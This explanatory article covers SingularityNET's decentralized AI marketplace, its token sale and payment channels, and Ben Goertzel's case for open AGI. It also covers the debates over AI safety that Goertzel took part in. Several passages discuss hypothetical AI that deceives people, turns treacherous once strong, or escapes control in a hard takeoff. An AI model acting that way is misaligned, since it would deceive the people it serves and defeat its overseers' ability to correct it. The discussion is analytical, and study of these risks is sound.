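# SingularityNET's decentralized AGI network and its claim to make AGI benevolent

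## What SingularityNET is and what it promises

SingularityNET is an online marketplace for artificial intelligence services. Its founders also expect it to produce the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. The founders, who set up the project in 2017, are Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher; David Hanson, who had earlier started the robot maker Hanson Robotics; and Simone Giacomelli, a blockchain specialist at the Italian firm Vulpem Ventures. The Innovator's *Will Blockchain Help Democratize And Improve AI?* profiled them before the launch. They think AGI is more likely to be good for humanity if many parties build it in the open than if one company or state builds it for itself.

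SingularityNET sells fairly ordinary software. According to the second edition of its whitepaper (SingularityNET, 2019), the services under development included speech recognition, face tracking and a program that detects which language a person is speaking. Developers list their programs on the network, and customers anywhere in the world pay to use them. The founders expected to compete with the AI services of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Goertzel told The Innovator that no company could match the cleverness of a worldwide community of developers, and that the open-source AI code already on the internet was of little use to clients outside the technology world.

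Programs can buy services on the marketplace too. A program that has to summarize a foreign film could buy a transcript from one seller and a translation from another. In an interview that The Sociable (2019) reported, Goertzel likened such trading to a "society of minds" that is more intelligent as a whole than any of its members. In the press release that FinSMEs (2017) reprinted, the company gave "a coordinated Artificial General Intelligence within the market network" as a long-term goal. The marketplace could succeed commercially for decades without ever producing AGI.

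### The basic terms

Goertzel's own account of general intelligence is more abstract than the definition above. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a book he wrote in 1991, where he defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He later came to think that a crisp definition was unnecessary, after reading the doctoral thesis of David Weinbaum, who treats intelligence as self-organization in which goals form and are later abandoned.

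The lack of an agreed test became a problem in September 2026. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold. If they are right, a single company built the first AGI, which SingularityNET's founders set out to avoid.

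A blockchain is a shared ledger. Many computers each hold a copy and check every new entry against the same rules, so no single operator can rewrite it, and strangers can pay each other without a bank. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. For example, a customer might deposit a payment in a smart contract, which would release the money once the seller presents the right proof. SingularityNET built its marketplace on Ethereum, a public blockchain that supports smart contracts.

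A token is a unit on the ledger that people can hold, trade and spend. SingularityNET issued its own, confusingly named AGI at first and later AGIX. From the start, the token was meant to let customers pay for services and give holders a say in running the network. Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017) described it as a tool for "democratic governance."

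On SingularityNET, an "agent" is any program that offers or requests services, intelligent or not, whereas current writing on AI usually uses the word for a model that plans and acts by itself. The sample service that SingularityNET publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a starting point for developers, does simple arithmetic. The AI runs off-chain, on ordinary servers, and the blockchain handles authorization and payment.

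### From OpenCog to the alliance

Goertzel was pursuing AGI before the marketplace existed. In the late 1990s he worked on Webmind, an attempt to run large numbers of pattern-recognizing programs across the internet. In 2023 he recalled that he and others were already thinking at the time about how to keep early AGI "out of the hands of centralized entities with narrow goals," though he concedes that his book of the period, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, left the politics in the background. The hardware of the time was inadequate for Webmind. A more tightly organized successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, found some practical uses, and in 2008 its developers released large parts of the code to the public as OpenCog.

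OpenCog attracted outside contributors, but it was hard to use and hard to scale. When two of its developers connected it to a neural-network library, it ran far slower than the networks it was supposed to work with. Around 2020, several of the developers began to consider rebuilding it almost from scratch. This led to Hyperon, which they intend to run on SingularityNET's infrastructure. Work on the AGI software began nine years before the company existed, and its successes and failures should be judged separately from the marketplace's.

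SingularityNET raised money for the marketplace through a token sale in December 2017, when such sales were at their most popular. Backers of an initial coin offering get tokens instead of equity (Fortune, 2017). SingularityNET's buyers could hope that AGIX would rise in price as the network gained users, and the founders encouraged that hope. They had Sophia, Hanson's humanoid robot, announce the sale at a technology conference in Lisbon.

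SingularityNET's token sale opened on 21 December with a limit of 5 ether, Ethereum's currency, per person. On 22 December, after 24 hours, the company lifted the limit, and buyers took the remaining tokens in 66 seconds. These dates come from the company's email to the community, which a user posted on the blogging site Steemit under the heading *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs* (TGE stands for "token generation event"). The press release is also dated 22 December. Vator reported in late November that the sale would begin on 8 December, and Invest in Blockchain's *Gone in 60 Seconds* dates it to 19 December, but the company's own account is better evidence than either.

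The press release also contains the claim that made the sale famous, that it raised $36 million in less than 60 seconds. This is slightly exaggerated. The rush lasted 66 seconds by the company's own count, and the $36 million includes whatever came in during the capped day before it, which is not broken out in the email. More than 20,000 people registered, for a total of about $361 million, ten times what the company had decided to accept. Identity checks cut the pool to 5,000, and a little over 4,000 took part. That is a broad base of backers for a start-up, but a tiny electorate for a technology that is supposed to serve everyone.

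The founders had told The Innovator that customers could use the network in mid-2018. The marketplace's beta version opened on 28 February 2019. In 2024 SingularityNET joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance). The partners agreed to merge their tokens, and holders of SingularityNET's token, AGIX, could exchange it for Fetch.ai's token, FET. The computing company CUDOS joined later, and Ocean left in October 2025.

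SingularityNET and its remaining partners released the Hyperon framework a month after Ocean left, on 19 November 2025 according to the dates in IT Brief UK's *SingularityNET stories*. Alongside it they released ASI:Chain, their own blockchain for linking AI agents. IT Brief UK reported that the chain's smart contracts are also meant to be written in Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa. If that works, the AGI software and the payment system will share a language for the first time.

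By late 2026, SingularityNET was part of a larger group, the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Goertzel is chief executive of both, according to a speaker's biography at SoCal Linux Expo. The alliance presents the marketplace as one of several connected tools, alongside a grant program in which token holders vote on developers' proposals. CUDOS and SingularityNET also sell computing power together as ASI:Cloud, according to a press release in The Defiant. The network has not produced an AGI. In an interview at a 2025 conference in Toronto, published by Cointelegraph as *In '93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized*, Goertzel predicted that one would launch in one to three years, or by 2028 at the latest.

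### Two promises

SingularityNET's founders make two promises that are easy to confuse. The first is that no single company, state or person will hold decisive power over the most capable AI. The second is that the AGI itself will act for the good of people.

SingularityNET's early publicity emphasized the promise about control more than the promise of benevolence. In its 2017 press release, the company said its infrastructure "could remove the control of AI from large, centralized institutions." In 2019, according to The Sociable's summary, Goertzel held that the blockchain was not yet crucial but would become so as AI grew more powerful, because it would leave control with the people who contribute to the technology and use it. In its 2019 whitepaper, SingularityNET listed technology that is "benevolent by human standards" among its key goals. Goertzel calls the hoped-for result Beneficial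 AGI, meaning AGI that promotes the flourishing of humans and other beings.

An AGI that runs a country's hospitals could be split among a thousand independent companies, with nobody able to steer the whole and each part earning its fee by cutting costs. The system might well learn to turn away the sickest patients, since they are the most expensive. The control promise would then hold, but the benevolence promise would fail. If the AGI instead belonged entirely to the health ministry, and the ministry's engineers had done their work well, it would look after every patient as a good doctor would. It would be benevolent even though a single actor controlled it. But the ministry could rewrite it overnight, so patients would be safe only for as long as the ministry left it alone.

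The link between decentralization and benevolence therefore needs an argument. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel offers the hypothesis that a democratic and decentralized basis for AGI will "more likely" give systems the flexibility and capacity for reflection from which advanced ethics can emerge. He leaves the argument for it outside the scope of that paper. A council that the community elected to study the network's governance went further, writing in SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint* that the network believes Beneficial AGI is "necessarily decentralized." This stronger claim needs very different evidence, since a single benevolent AGI controlled by one owner would refute it but not Goertzel's hypothesis.

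The same council complained that nobody was asking what "beneficial" meant or who would benefit. The complaint has some force, since the founders used the word for at least two things. One was what people would do with AI. The founders planned to set aside a percentage of the network's AI resources for "benefit tasks" that the community would choose by vote, such as analyzing biomedical data or helping to educate children in developing countries. A machine with bad aims of its own could perform all of these tasks and still be dangerous.

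In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, replied that the lesson was less about getting AGI "into the right hands" than about good and evil dynamics that run through every person and institution. One can read this as a reason to trust no single owner, which supports the control promise. But if these dynamics run through everyone, adding more owners does not obviously make AGI more benevolent.

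### Code, computation and decisions

SingularityNET often uses the word "decentralized," which can mean at least three things: many independent parties may share the code, the computation or the decisions.

Code is decentralized when anyone can read, copy and change it. SingularityNET does well on this measure, with 173 public repositories listed on its GitHub page, including the smart contracts that run the marketplace. Computation is decentralized when the machines belong to many independent owners. Ethereum's ledger meets that description, and so would the version of Hyperon that Goertzel sketched in 2021, with a store of knowledge spanning subnetworks that different parties create, own and maintain. However, according to Cointelegraph, SingularityNET has put $53 million into a modular supercomputer, which suggests more centralized ownership of the hardware. Decisions are decentralized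 when many people have a real say in what the system does, who gets paid and what its builders work on next.

Any of these can exist without the others. A company can publish all its code and still run the only widely used copy on its own machines, under its own board. A laboratory can run a secret program on a hundred thousand home computers while three people choose the tasks. A cooperative can let its members vote on every question while renting closed software on one firm's server.

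The promise about control depends most on who makes the decisions. Open code has some value because it lets a dissatisfied user leave with a copy, but a copy of an AGI is little use to someone who cannot afford the hardware to run it. Spreading a system across many machines makes it harder to shut down or seize, even for people with good reason to shut it down. Neither open code nor scattered machines give the public a vote. SingularityNET's elected council took the same view, defining decentralization as bringing more people into decision-making while keeping decisions effective. It said that neither open-source code nor a blockchain could substitute for including the people AGI will affect. By that standard, the council found only "pockets of decentralization practices" in the project. It wanted the SingularityNET Foundation, the body behind the network, to hand over its powers step by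 step until self-governing processes managed all of the Foundation's operations.

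## The argument for open AGI built by many agents

Goertzel developed most of his case for open AGI between 2010 and 2015, before SingularityNET existed, and much of it in disputes with former partners at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. This non-profit, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how to make AGI safe. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente jointly funded the start of OpenCog. Goertzel was the institute's director of research for a while, though he says OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The institute dropped the project after new leaders took over. Its best-known thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had come to believe that an AGI built without extraordinary precautions would probably kill everyone.

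Both sides expected a "singularity," the point when machines smarter than people change the world faster than anyone can foresee. They disagreed about whether people could safely approach it by trial and error, in public.

### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET, the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also carried. The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving it safe is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself, from four premises:

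1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift into something with little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: it rewrites itself and becomes vastly more intelligent, too fast for people to stop it.
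4. A hard takeoff will probably end in disaster unless it starts from an AGI whose makers have proved it friendly.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he accepted only the first premise as reasonably plausible. He considered human values robust because they had changed many times and survived. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a system had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth premise was. He wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as game characters and robot maids, study their ethics along with their intelligence, and then let humanity decide what to do next. He argued that delay also did harm, since people were dying every day of diseases that AGI might cure.

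He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a program applies to a real machine only if our physics is right, and nobody had defined "friendly" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its goals while improving itself, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

Goertzel (2015) later answered the first premise more fully in *Superintelligence*, a long review of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. In 2010 he had listed Bostrom among the futurists who rejected the Scary Idea, but he found a more careful version of it in Bostrom's book. He objected that an AGI "engineered and taught by humans is not random." This is a good reply to the claim that building an AGI is like picking a mind at random. It is a much weaker reply to the institute's other argument, that human values are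 a small target and people could aim at them and miss.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, pressed Goertzel on this in a written exchange. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel felt this goal was stupid and somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, and that a machine could pursue it with great intelligence.

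*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses two of Bostrom's claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents will seek things like resources and survival, because these help with so many different goals. Goertzel allowed that the orthogonality thesis might be true "in principle" but did not think this mattered. He proposed an "interdependency thesis" instead: in practice, a system's intelligence has a lot to do with which goals it is likely to have. He thought, for example, that a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up doing something less idiotic.

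Muehlhauser argued that people want something complex and fragile and do not know exactly what it is, so a machine powerful enough to reshape the world would almost certainly aim at something else. Goertzel answered that such a mind might not be "optimizing" anything, just as a dog's idea of eating and mating does not explain a human life. That may be right, but a mind whose motives we cannot describe could still harm us.

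By the end of his exchange with Muehlhauser, Goertzel conceded that neither side had much of an argument. His intuition was that OpenCog, properly raised, would turn out benevolent, but he could rationally defend only the claim that it might. "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition," he said. He also pointed out that society asks for much less evidence from someone who wants to try something than from someone who wants to stop it. That standard applies to most software projects, but it is a poor one for a project that might kill people who never agreed to take part.

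### Nine ways to improve the odds

If nobody can guarantee a friendly AGI, builders can still try to make one more likely. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) suggests how. Most of its examples come from OpenCog, which Joel Pitt worked on with Goertzel.

They first argued that governments would not stop AGI, because no one could draw a clear legal line between AGI and ordinary useful software, and a country that held back would give its rivals the advantage. They also argued that a ban that some countries broke might be worse than none, because it would move the work to places that cared less about ethics.

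The table lists the nine proposals. Goertzel and Pitt wrote them five years before the marketplace existed, so the last column is a judgment of how far a network like SingularityNET could carry out each one.

| Proposal | What it involves | Could a marketplace do it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the AGI capable of integrated ethical knowledge | Combining reasoning, empathy, habit and memories of similar cases | No, this is a matter of design |
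| 2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, stage by stage | Teachers who set an example, reward, reproach and explain | Hardly, since customers pay for work rather than for moral lessons |
| 3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals | A few top goals, from which the system derives the rest | No, this is a matter of design |
| 4. Keep early self-improvement slow and involve people closely | A built-in motive to consult others before changing itself | No, and buyers may well prefer whatever improves fastest |
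| 5. Link it tightly to the "Global Brain" | Connecting it to the internet and to many kinds of people | Partly, by supplying data, tools and contacts |
| 6. Build consensus between people who disagree | Online tools for long and serious exchanges | Not through trade, though members could use such tools to set the rules |
| 7. Create a mutually supportive community of AGIs | Many AGIs with similar ethics, which correct each other | Partly, since it can gather many programs but cannot make their ethics alike |
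| 8. Advance AGI software and AGI ethics together | Revising the theory and the designs at every stage | No, though it could pay for the research |
| 9. Develop AGI sooner rather than later | Starting while computers are still slow | Partly, by raising money |

Most of the list concerns how people design and teach an AGI, and a company could follow those suggestions in private. The plan for teaching OpenCog, for example, was to have it control a video game character while human players showed it how to behave and rewarded or scolded it. The proposal about goals deliberately departs from human psychology. People drop their goals, confuse them and abuse power when nobody is watching, so Goertzel and Pitt did not want to give a mind like ours to something far more powerful than us.

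Goertzel and Pitt's ninth proposal seems to contradict their fourth, an irony they admitted. They reasoned that the same AGI design will progress more slowly on current computers than on those of ten years later, so starting early leaves more time for ethics to keep up. In 2012 they could write that practical work was in no danger of outrunning the theory, but every improvement in hardware since then has weakened the case for hurrying.

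The seventh proposal, which Goertzel and Pitt took from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, comes closest to what SingularityNET later promised. The idea is that in a society of many AGIs with roughly equal power and similar ethics, if one starts to behave badly, the others can correct it. Goertzel and Pitt thought this would work better if the AGIs could easily read much of each other's minds, and they planned a kind of translation system, Psynese, so that one OpenCog could follow another's thoughts. They compared such a society to Bitcoin and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, which keep working properly as long as most of their members follow the rules.

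A marketplace supplies the crowd of agents, but not the other conditions. Sellers on SingularityNET run their programs on their own servers, so other programs on the network have access to their output but not their reasoning. Selling on the same market also doesn't give programs similar ethics. Goertzel and Pitt also warned of a hard takeoff by one AGI, a danger that no marketplace removes. If that AGI suddenly becomes much more powerful than the rest and its values change at the same time, the others can do nothing. They hoped that a lone AGI would struggle to take over everyone else's resources before the community reacted, but this again depends on a slow takeoff.

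### Why openness should help

Goertzel and Pitt said they believed "intuitively" that open development is safer, but that nobody could weigh the benefits against the risks rigorously. The researcher Bill Hibbard also favored open development. On his website, Goertzel points readers to a paper on open-source AI that Hibbard presented at the first AGI conference in 2008.

One of their reasons is that more people can find mistakes in a program when anyone can read it. Programmers call this Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Outside theorists can also point out design flaws that a secret laboratory would never hear about. Open review works well for bugs that are visible in the code. But an AGI that learns its values from experience does not store them in its source code, so volunteers could read every line without noticing that it had learned to lie.

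People with bad aims can also use open code. Goertzel and Pitt raised this problem and gave a sociological answer. They argued that much knowledge about dangerous technologies is already public and that there are many terrorist groups, but that the people who join them can rarely turn this knowledge into working machines. In his 2015 review, Goertzel extended the point to ISIS and to dictators, who he thought would move much more slowly than the world's developers. This is reassuring only while the work is hard, because someone who downloads a finished AGI does not need to know how to build one.

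OpenAI co-founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman gave a similar reason for openness in December 2015, arguing that the best defense against misuse of AI was to give as many people as possible access to it. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, and it has since kept its strongest models closed.

The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the founders' reasoning that same month in an essay called *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that if AGI is hard to control and improves quickly, openness lets the most careless person in the world decide when to switch it on. A careful researcher will stop to work on control, while a careless one can take everything the careful one has published and use it immediately. Alexander granted that openness is better if progress is slow and control is easy, because it then stops anyone from gaining too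 much power by owning the only AGI.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that it is probably good for developers to share their safety methods and be open about their goals. But sharing source code and scientific results, and perhaps even revealing how capable their systems are, could narrow the gap between competitors around the time advanced AI arrives. A narrower gap would leave the leading developer less time for safety work, since it could spend six months on safety and still finish first with a two-year lead but not with a two-week one.

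Goertzel's earlier writings contain two replies to this sort of argument. The first is that an AGI would visibly reach human level before any hard takeoff, which would give people some warning. The second is that secrecy is poor protection. Goertzel and Pitt noted that outsiders can take a closed project by force, its leaders can be corrupted, and a disgruntled member can leave with the work. This second reply is sound, but it shows only that secret work may leak, while publishing the work is certain to reveal it. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on the speed of takeoff, since Alexander and Goertzel nearly agree if it is slow.

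Another of Goertzel's reasons is that an open project can draw on the "creative, technical, moral, and social insight of the whole world." In practice, the contributors are those with the time and skill to write code, a small and unusual part of the world. Even if everyone took part, someone would have to turn their conflicting values into goals for a machine. Yudkowsky had proposed having a specialized AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were." Goertzel and Pitt doubted that these wishes would converge. They wanted people to blend their views themselves into a "coherent blended volition," in which everyone agrees that enough of the essence of their own view has survived. They modeled this on a method that had helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents explore possible futures together in detail.

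Blending people's views is an attractive idea, but Goertzel and Pitt saw that the internet tends to sort people into groups that already agree. A vote would not blend their views either, since the result may include nothing from the losing side.

Openness might also let an AGI learn ethics by taking part in human life. Goertzel and Pitt imagined it interacting with many people at once, for instance through characters in online games, and learning from their responses. As rough measures of success, they suggested counting how often people returned to a character or helped it reach its goals, but a character that charmed and deceived people would also score well on both. Cox (2015), a philosopher at the College of the Atlantic, took up their project a few years later and identified a different problem, arguing in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation* that mainstream ethical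 theories were themselves poorly suited to building and educating a friendly AGI.

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is a more serious difficulty for learning by participation. A weak AI may behave well because it is weak, and stop once it is strong enough to get its way. Its earlier good behavior is no evidence against this, because a treacherous AI would have behaved the same way. Goertzel agreed that nobody could rule this out, but he saw no reason to think it likely. He suggested testing less intelligent systems to see when they turn on their makers. Such tests are worth doing, although a system too weak to gain from treachery may not show what a stronger one would do.

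Goertzel was most passionate in his distrust of secret elites. He accused Yudkowsky's circle of "Friendly AI vanguardism," the belief that only a tiny group of exceptionally rational people can be trusted with AGI. He found the same attitude in Bostrom, who had described an international project whose scientists might live in isolation, with a single channel to the outside world. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel consulted, called this approach "the highway to tyranny" because people with guns and money would control the few who controlled the AGI.

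Under Bostrom's proposal, a few scientists, perhaps only one, would do the work, but many people would have a say in the project's aims, for instance through the United Nations. An open-source project can easily have hundreds of contributors but only two or three people who decide what goes in. Goertzel's better objection was that, after living in the Washington area for nine years and working with government agencies, he could not picture them running such a project. By 2015 the real rivals of open AGI were Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM, rather than a UN-backed project. Against these companies, the case for openness rests on who holds power over AGI and does not depend on the claim that open AGI will have better values.

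### The AI Nanny

During the same years, Goertzel proposed a plan that looks like the opposite of this. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he suggested building one powerful AGI to keep the world under control while people work out how to reach a good singularity. An academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, followed in January 2012.

The Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a huge number of robots, and it would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission. It would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly making itself smarter, and against doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if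 they knew about it. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel's argument starts from the claim that nobody can halt technological progress. As technology advances, he argued, small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources, and people become less able to watch them all. He did not want a permanent halt to new technology, and he thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AGI that could be relied on to bring about a good singularity. He therefore reluctantly settled on the Nanny as a temporary guardian, describing it as "odious," like government, but perhaps just as necessary.

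The plan conflicts with the promise that no single actor will hold decisive power. Goertzel accepted that installing a Nanny would take either one party acting without everyone else's permission or closer cooperation between governments than exists today. In 2015 he wrote that it would "in a sense be a kind of 'police state,'" though a compassionate one. To reconcile the plan with openness, he proposed that an "open, international, democratic community and process" build the Nanny. That would spread decisions among many people during the design, but once the Nanny was switched on, the protection would consist of its being programmed to respect majorities and to give up control. Goertzel answered "Oops" when asked what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw shortly after that.

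The Nanny proposal is also hard to reconcile with the reasons for openness. If small groups can do ever more harm with ever less skill, publishing the code of an AGI is dangerous, and Goertzel and Pitt's reassurance that terrorists lack the skill will not hold for long. Goertzel also needed the Nanny to keep its original goals for two centuries. When critics asked why it would not choose new ones, he told them not to anthropomorphize, because a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. A year later he told Muehlhauser that a superintelligence would probably not stick to a stupid goal. These answers need not contradict each other, since the Nanny is only mildly superhuman and cannot freely rewrite itself. But his answer about the Nanny is close to what Yudkowsky's side had been saying about AGI in general.

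*Nanny AI*, an entry in an online reference work, summarizes a further objection from Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon, that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly AGI. Goertzel had already called it "wholly implausible" that the Nanny could be the harder of the two. Both claims may be right, because the easier task can still require a machine to understand what people want. For example, the Nanny's makers would have to explain to it which actions "a strong majority" would oppose, and if it misunderstood, it could act on the mistake using every camera and robot on Earth.

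### From open code to a decentralized network

By 2021 Goertzel no longer thought that open code was enough. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* he points out that modern AI systems get their abilities from data, and that an AGI would get most of its abilities from experience. If a company publishes the program but runs the live system privately, on data that only it holds, the public can read the code but cannot control the AGI. He therefore proposed decentralizing the running system as well, which is SingularityNET's role in the argument.

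Goertzel's hypothesis that a democratic, decentralized basis makes ethical AGI more likely depends on a theory of moral growth he had developed with Stephan Bugaj. In this theory, a mind starts with erratic empathy, moves on to the golden rule and respect for law, and then to a reasoned system of principles. At the final, "reflective" stage, it examines its principles and revises them using reason, experience and empathy. Few people get that far, but Goertzel thinks AGIs could eventually go further than any human.

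According to Goertzel, an AGI that simply obeys its corporate or military creators will not become benevolent. He sums up the work of the best-funded AI teams as "selling, killing, spying and gambling," and he thinks these purposes leave little room for the experiments and self-examination that moral growth requires. He argues that a network that many people own and teach would leave more room for both.

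This argument has two gaps. First, removing a narrow-minded owner does not give an AGI broader aims, since it still has to work for somebody, and customers of a decentralized market can pay for spying and gambling just as a company's board can order them. Second, an AGI that is free to revise its principles may improve them, or it may reason its way out of caring about people. Goertzel and Pitt had recommended relatively stable goals, presumably with this danger in mind. In 2021 Goertzel still acknowledged that a version of GOLEM with some parts permanently fixed would be easier to prove safe, though he found something peculiar in letting a simpler mind constrain a more advanced one forever.

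In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt wrote that open development of AGI was probably preferable, for qualitative reasons, and that neither open nor closed development was a panacea. Goertzel described this conclusion more confidently in his 2021 overview, where he wrote that they had concluded that the benefits of open development outweigh the risks. The overview adds a good argument about data and control, but no experiment in which a decentralized system developed better ethics than a centralized one.

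He wrote that if the hypothesis is right, engineers must design AGI to run without heavy reliance on central control. Among other things, that requires a shared language that lets programs describe what they do, find partners and agree on terms without a human in between.

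## How AI services are listed, called and paid for

SingularityNET's software handles listings and payments, but the shared language that programs would need to choose and call services themselves is unfinished. A person therefore usually still has to pick the service and write the code that calls it.

### Listing a service

Suppose a developer wants to sell a program that transcribes speech. She adds an entry to the Registry, a smart contract that lists organizations and their services. Storage on Ethereum is expensive, so the entry is short and points to a longer description with the price, her server's address and the required request format. She stores that description off-chain in the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a file-sharing network that computes each file's address from its contents. A customer can therefore check that the description is the one she listed. If she changes it,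 its address changes too, and she has to update the Registry.

Customers can search the Registry by organization, service name or tag, according to SingularityNET's notes on its contracts. Most people would start instead at the marketplace website, which is less decentralized because it shows only what SingularityNET's developer portal calls "a curated set of services." A service left off the website stays in the Registry, but most visitors won't see it.

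The developer also installs the "daemon," a program that runs alongside her own. The daemon receives each request, checks the payment, passes the request to her transcription program and sends back the answer, so her program needs no blockchain code. According to SingularityNET's guide to the daemon, it downloads the service's description from an IPFS server on SingularityNET's own domain unless the seller chooses another server. Sellers can also give particular users a number of free calls, so customers can try a service before depositing money.

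Customers can call the service from the website, from a command line or from their own code, using a Python library. In each case the service runs on whatever machine the seller has chosen. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues planned to distribute the hosting as well, by packaging parts of Hyperon as SingularityNET agents and running them through two related projects, HyperCycle and NuNet.

### Payment channels

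Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction and takes time to confirm it, which was a serious problem for a marketplace where one call might cost less than a cent. According to SingularityNET's guide to an early test version of the platform, customers had to create and fund a separate contract, called a Job, before calling a service. Goertzel acknowledged Ethereum's scaling problem when the marketplace opened in 2019, though he told The Sociable that Ethereum had been the right choice.

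The current design replaces the Jobs with one shared contract, the Multi-Party Escrow, which holds customers' deposits. A customer can open a payment channel within it to a particular seller. The customer signs for a running total, and the seller collects from the deposit now and then. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives lower Ethereum fees as the reason for this design.

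Here is an example with invented numbers. A newspaper wants to use the transcription service, which costs 2 tokens per call.

1. The newspaper deposits 100 tokens in the escrow contract.
2. It opens a channel to the developer, puts 60 of the tokens into it and sets an expiration date a month away. It cannot take those 60 back before then unless the developer closes the channel.
3. With its first request, it sends a signed message that authorizes the developer to collect 2 tokens. With the second it authorizes 4, and with the third 6. Each message replaces the one before it, so the developer only has to keep the latest.
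4. After ten calls she holds an authorization for 20 tokens. She submits it to the escrow contract, which pays her 20 and leaves 40 in the channel.
5. The count starts again from zero. The newspaper makes five more calls, and she collects another 10 tokens.
6. The channel expires, and the newspaper takes back the remaining 30. It can also withdraw the 40 tokens that it never put into the channel.

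The blockchain lags behind the real balance for most of that time:

| Event (illustrative numbers) | Signed for but not yet collected | Collected by the developer | Still in the channel, according to the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel opens | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| First call | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Tenth call | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| First claim | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Five more calls | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Second claim | 0 | 30 | 30 |
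| Expiration and refund | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The developer has earned 30 tokens and the newspaper has 70 left. Only a few of these steps used the blockchain. With a large enough deposit, 15,000 calls would have required no more blockchain steps than these 15 did.

Between claims, the daemon checks each request before passing it on. It confirms that the signature is genuine, that the new total equals the old total plus the price, that this total does not exceed the funds in the channel, and that the channel is not about to expire. The last check protects the seller, because once the channel expires the customer can withdraw everything the seller has not yet claimed. The customer can extend the expiry date and add funds at any time.

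Each signed message identifies the escrow contract and the channel, and includes the amount and a counter called a nonce. The nonce goes up by one whenever the developer makes a claim, which stops her from cashing the same authorization twice. It also lets both sides continue without waiting for Ethereum. Suppose the developer has just sent in her claim for 20 tokens and the newspaper immediately makes another call. The blockchain may still show 60 tokens in the channel, but the newspaper can subtract the 20 claimed under the old nonce and the 2 authorized under the new one, which leaves 38.

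The newspaper takes a small risk by signing the authorization before it sees the transcript. If the developer takes the authorization and sends back nothing, the newspaper loses 2 tokens, and the rest of its deposit stays locked until the channel expires. This is a general weakness of paying in advance. *Off-Chain Payment Protocols*, a comparison of such systems, assumes that prepaying users get no cryptographic guarantee of delivery and simply change providers when they are unhappy. That is tolerable when a call costs very little, but it would be a poor way to buy something as expensive as a month of medical research.

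### Agents hiring agents

In a passage quoted by Bitcoin Magazine, the 2017 whitepaper promised that AI agents could "exchange work and subcontract with a high degree of flexibility." The Innovator (2017) reported that the agents would also agree on the value of the work and pay each other automatically.

In an example from a profile on the token-tracking site DEX Screener, someone asks the robot Sophia to summarize a video on a web page. Sophia passes the request to Agent A, which finds and pays two specialists, Agent B to transcribe the video and Agent C to summarize the text. SingularityNET's early agent code came with a similar example, a program that summarizes documents for a company. The program would write the text summary and assemble the final product itself, but it might pay outside agents for other tasks, such as processing video.

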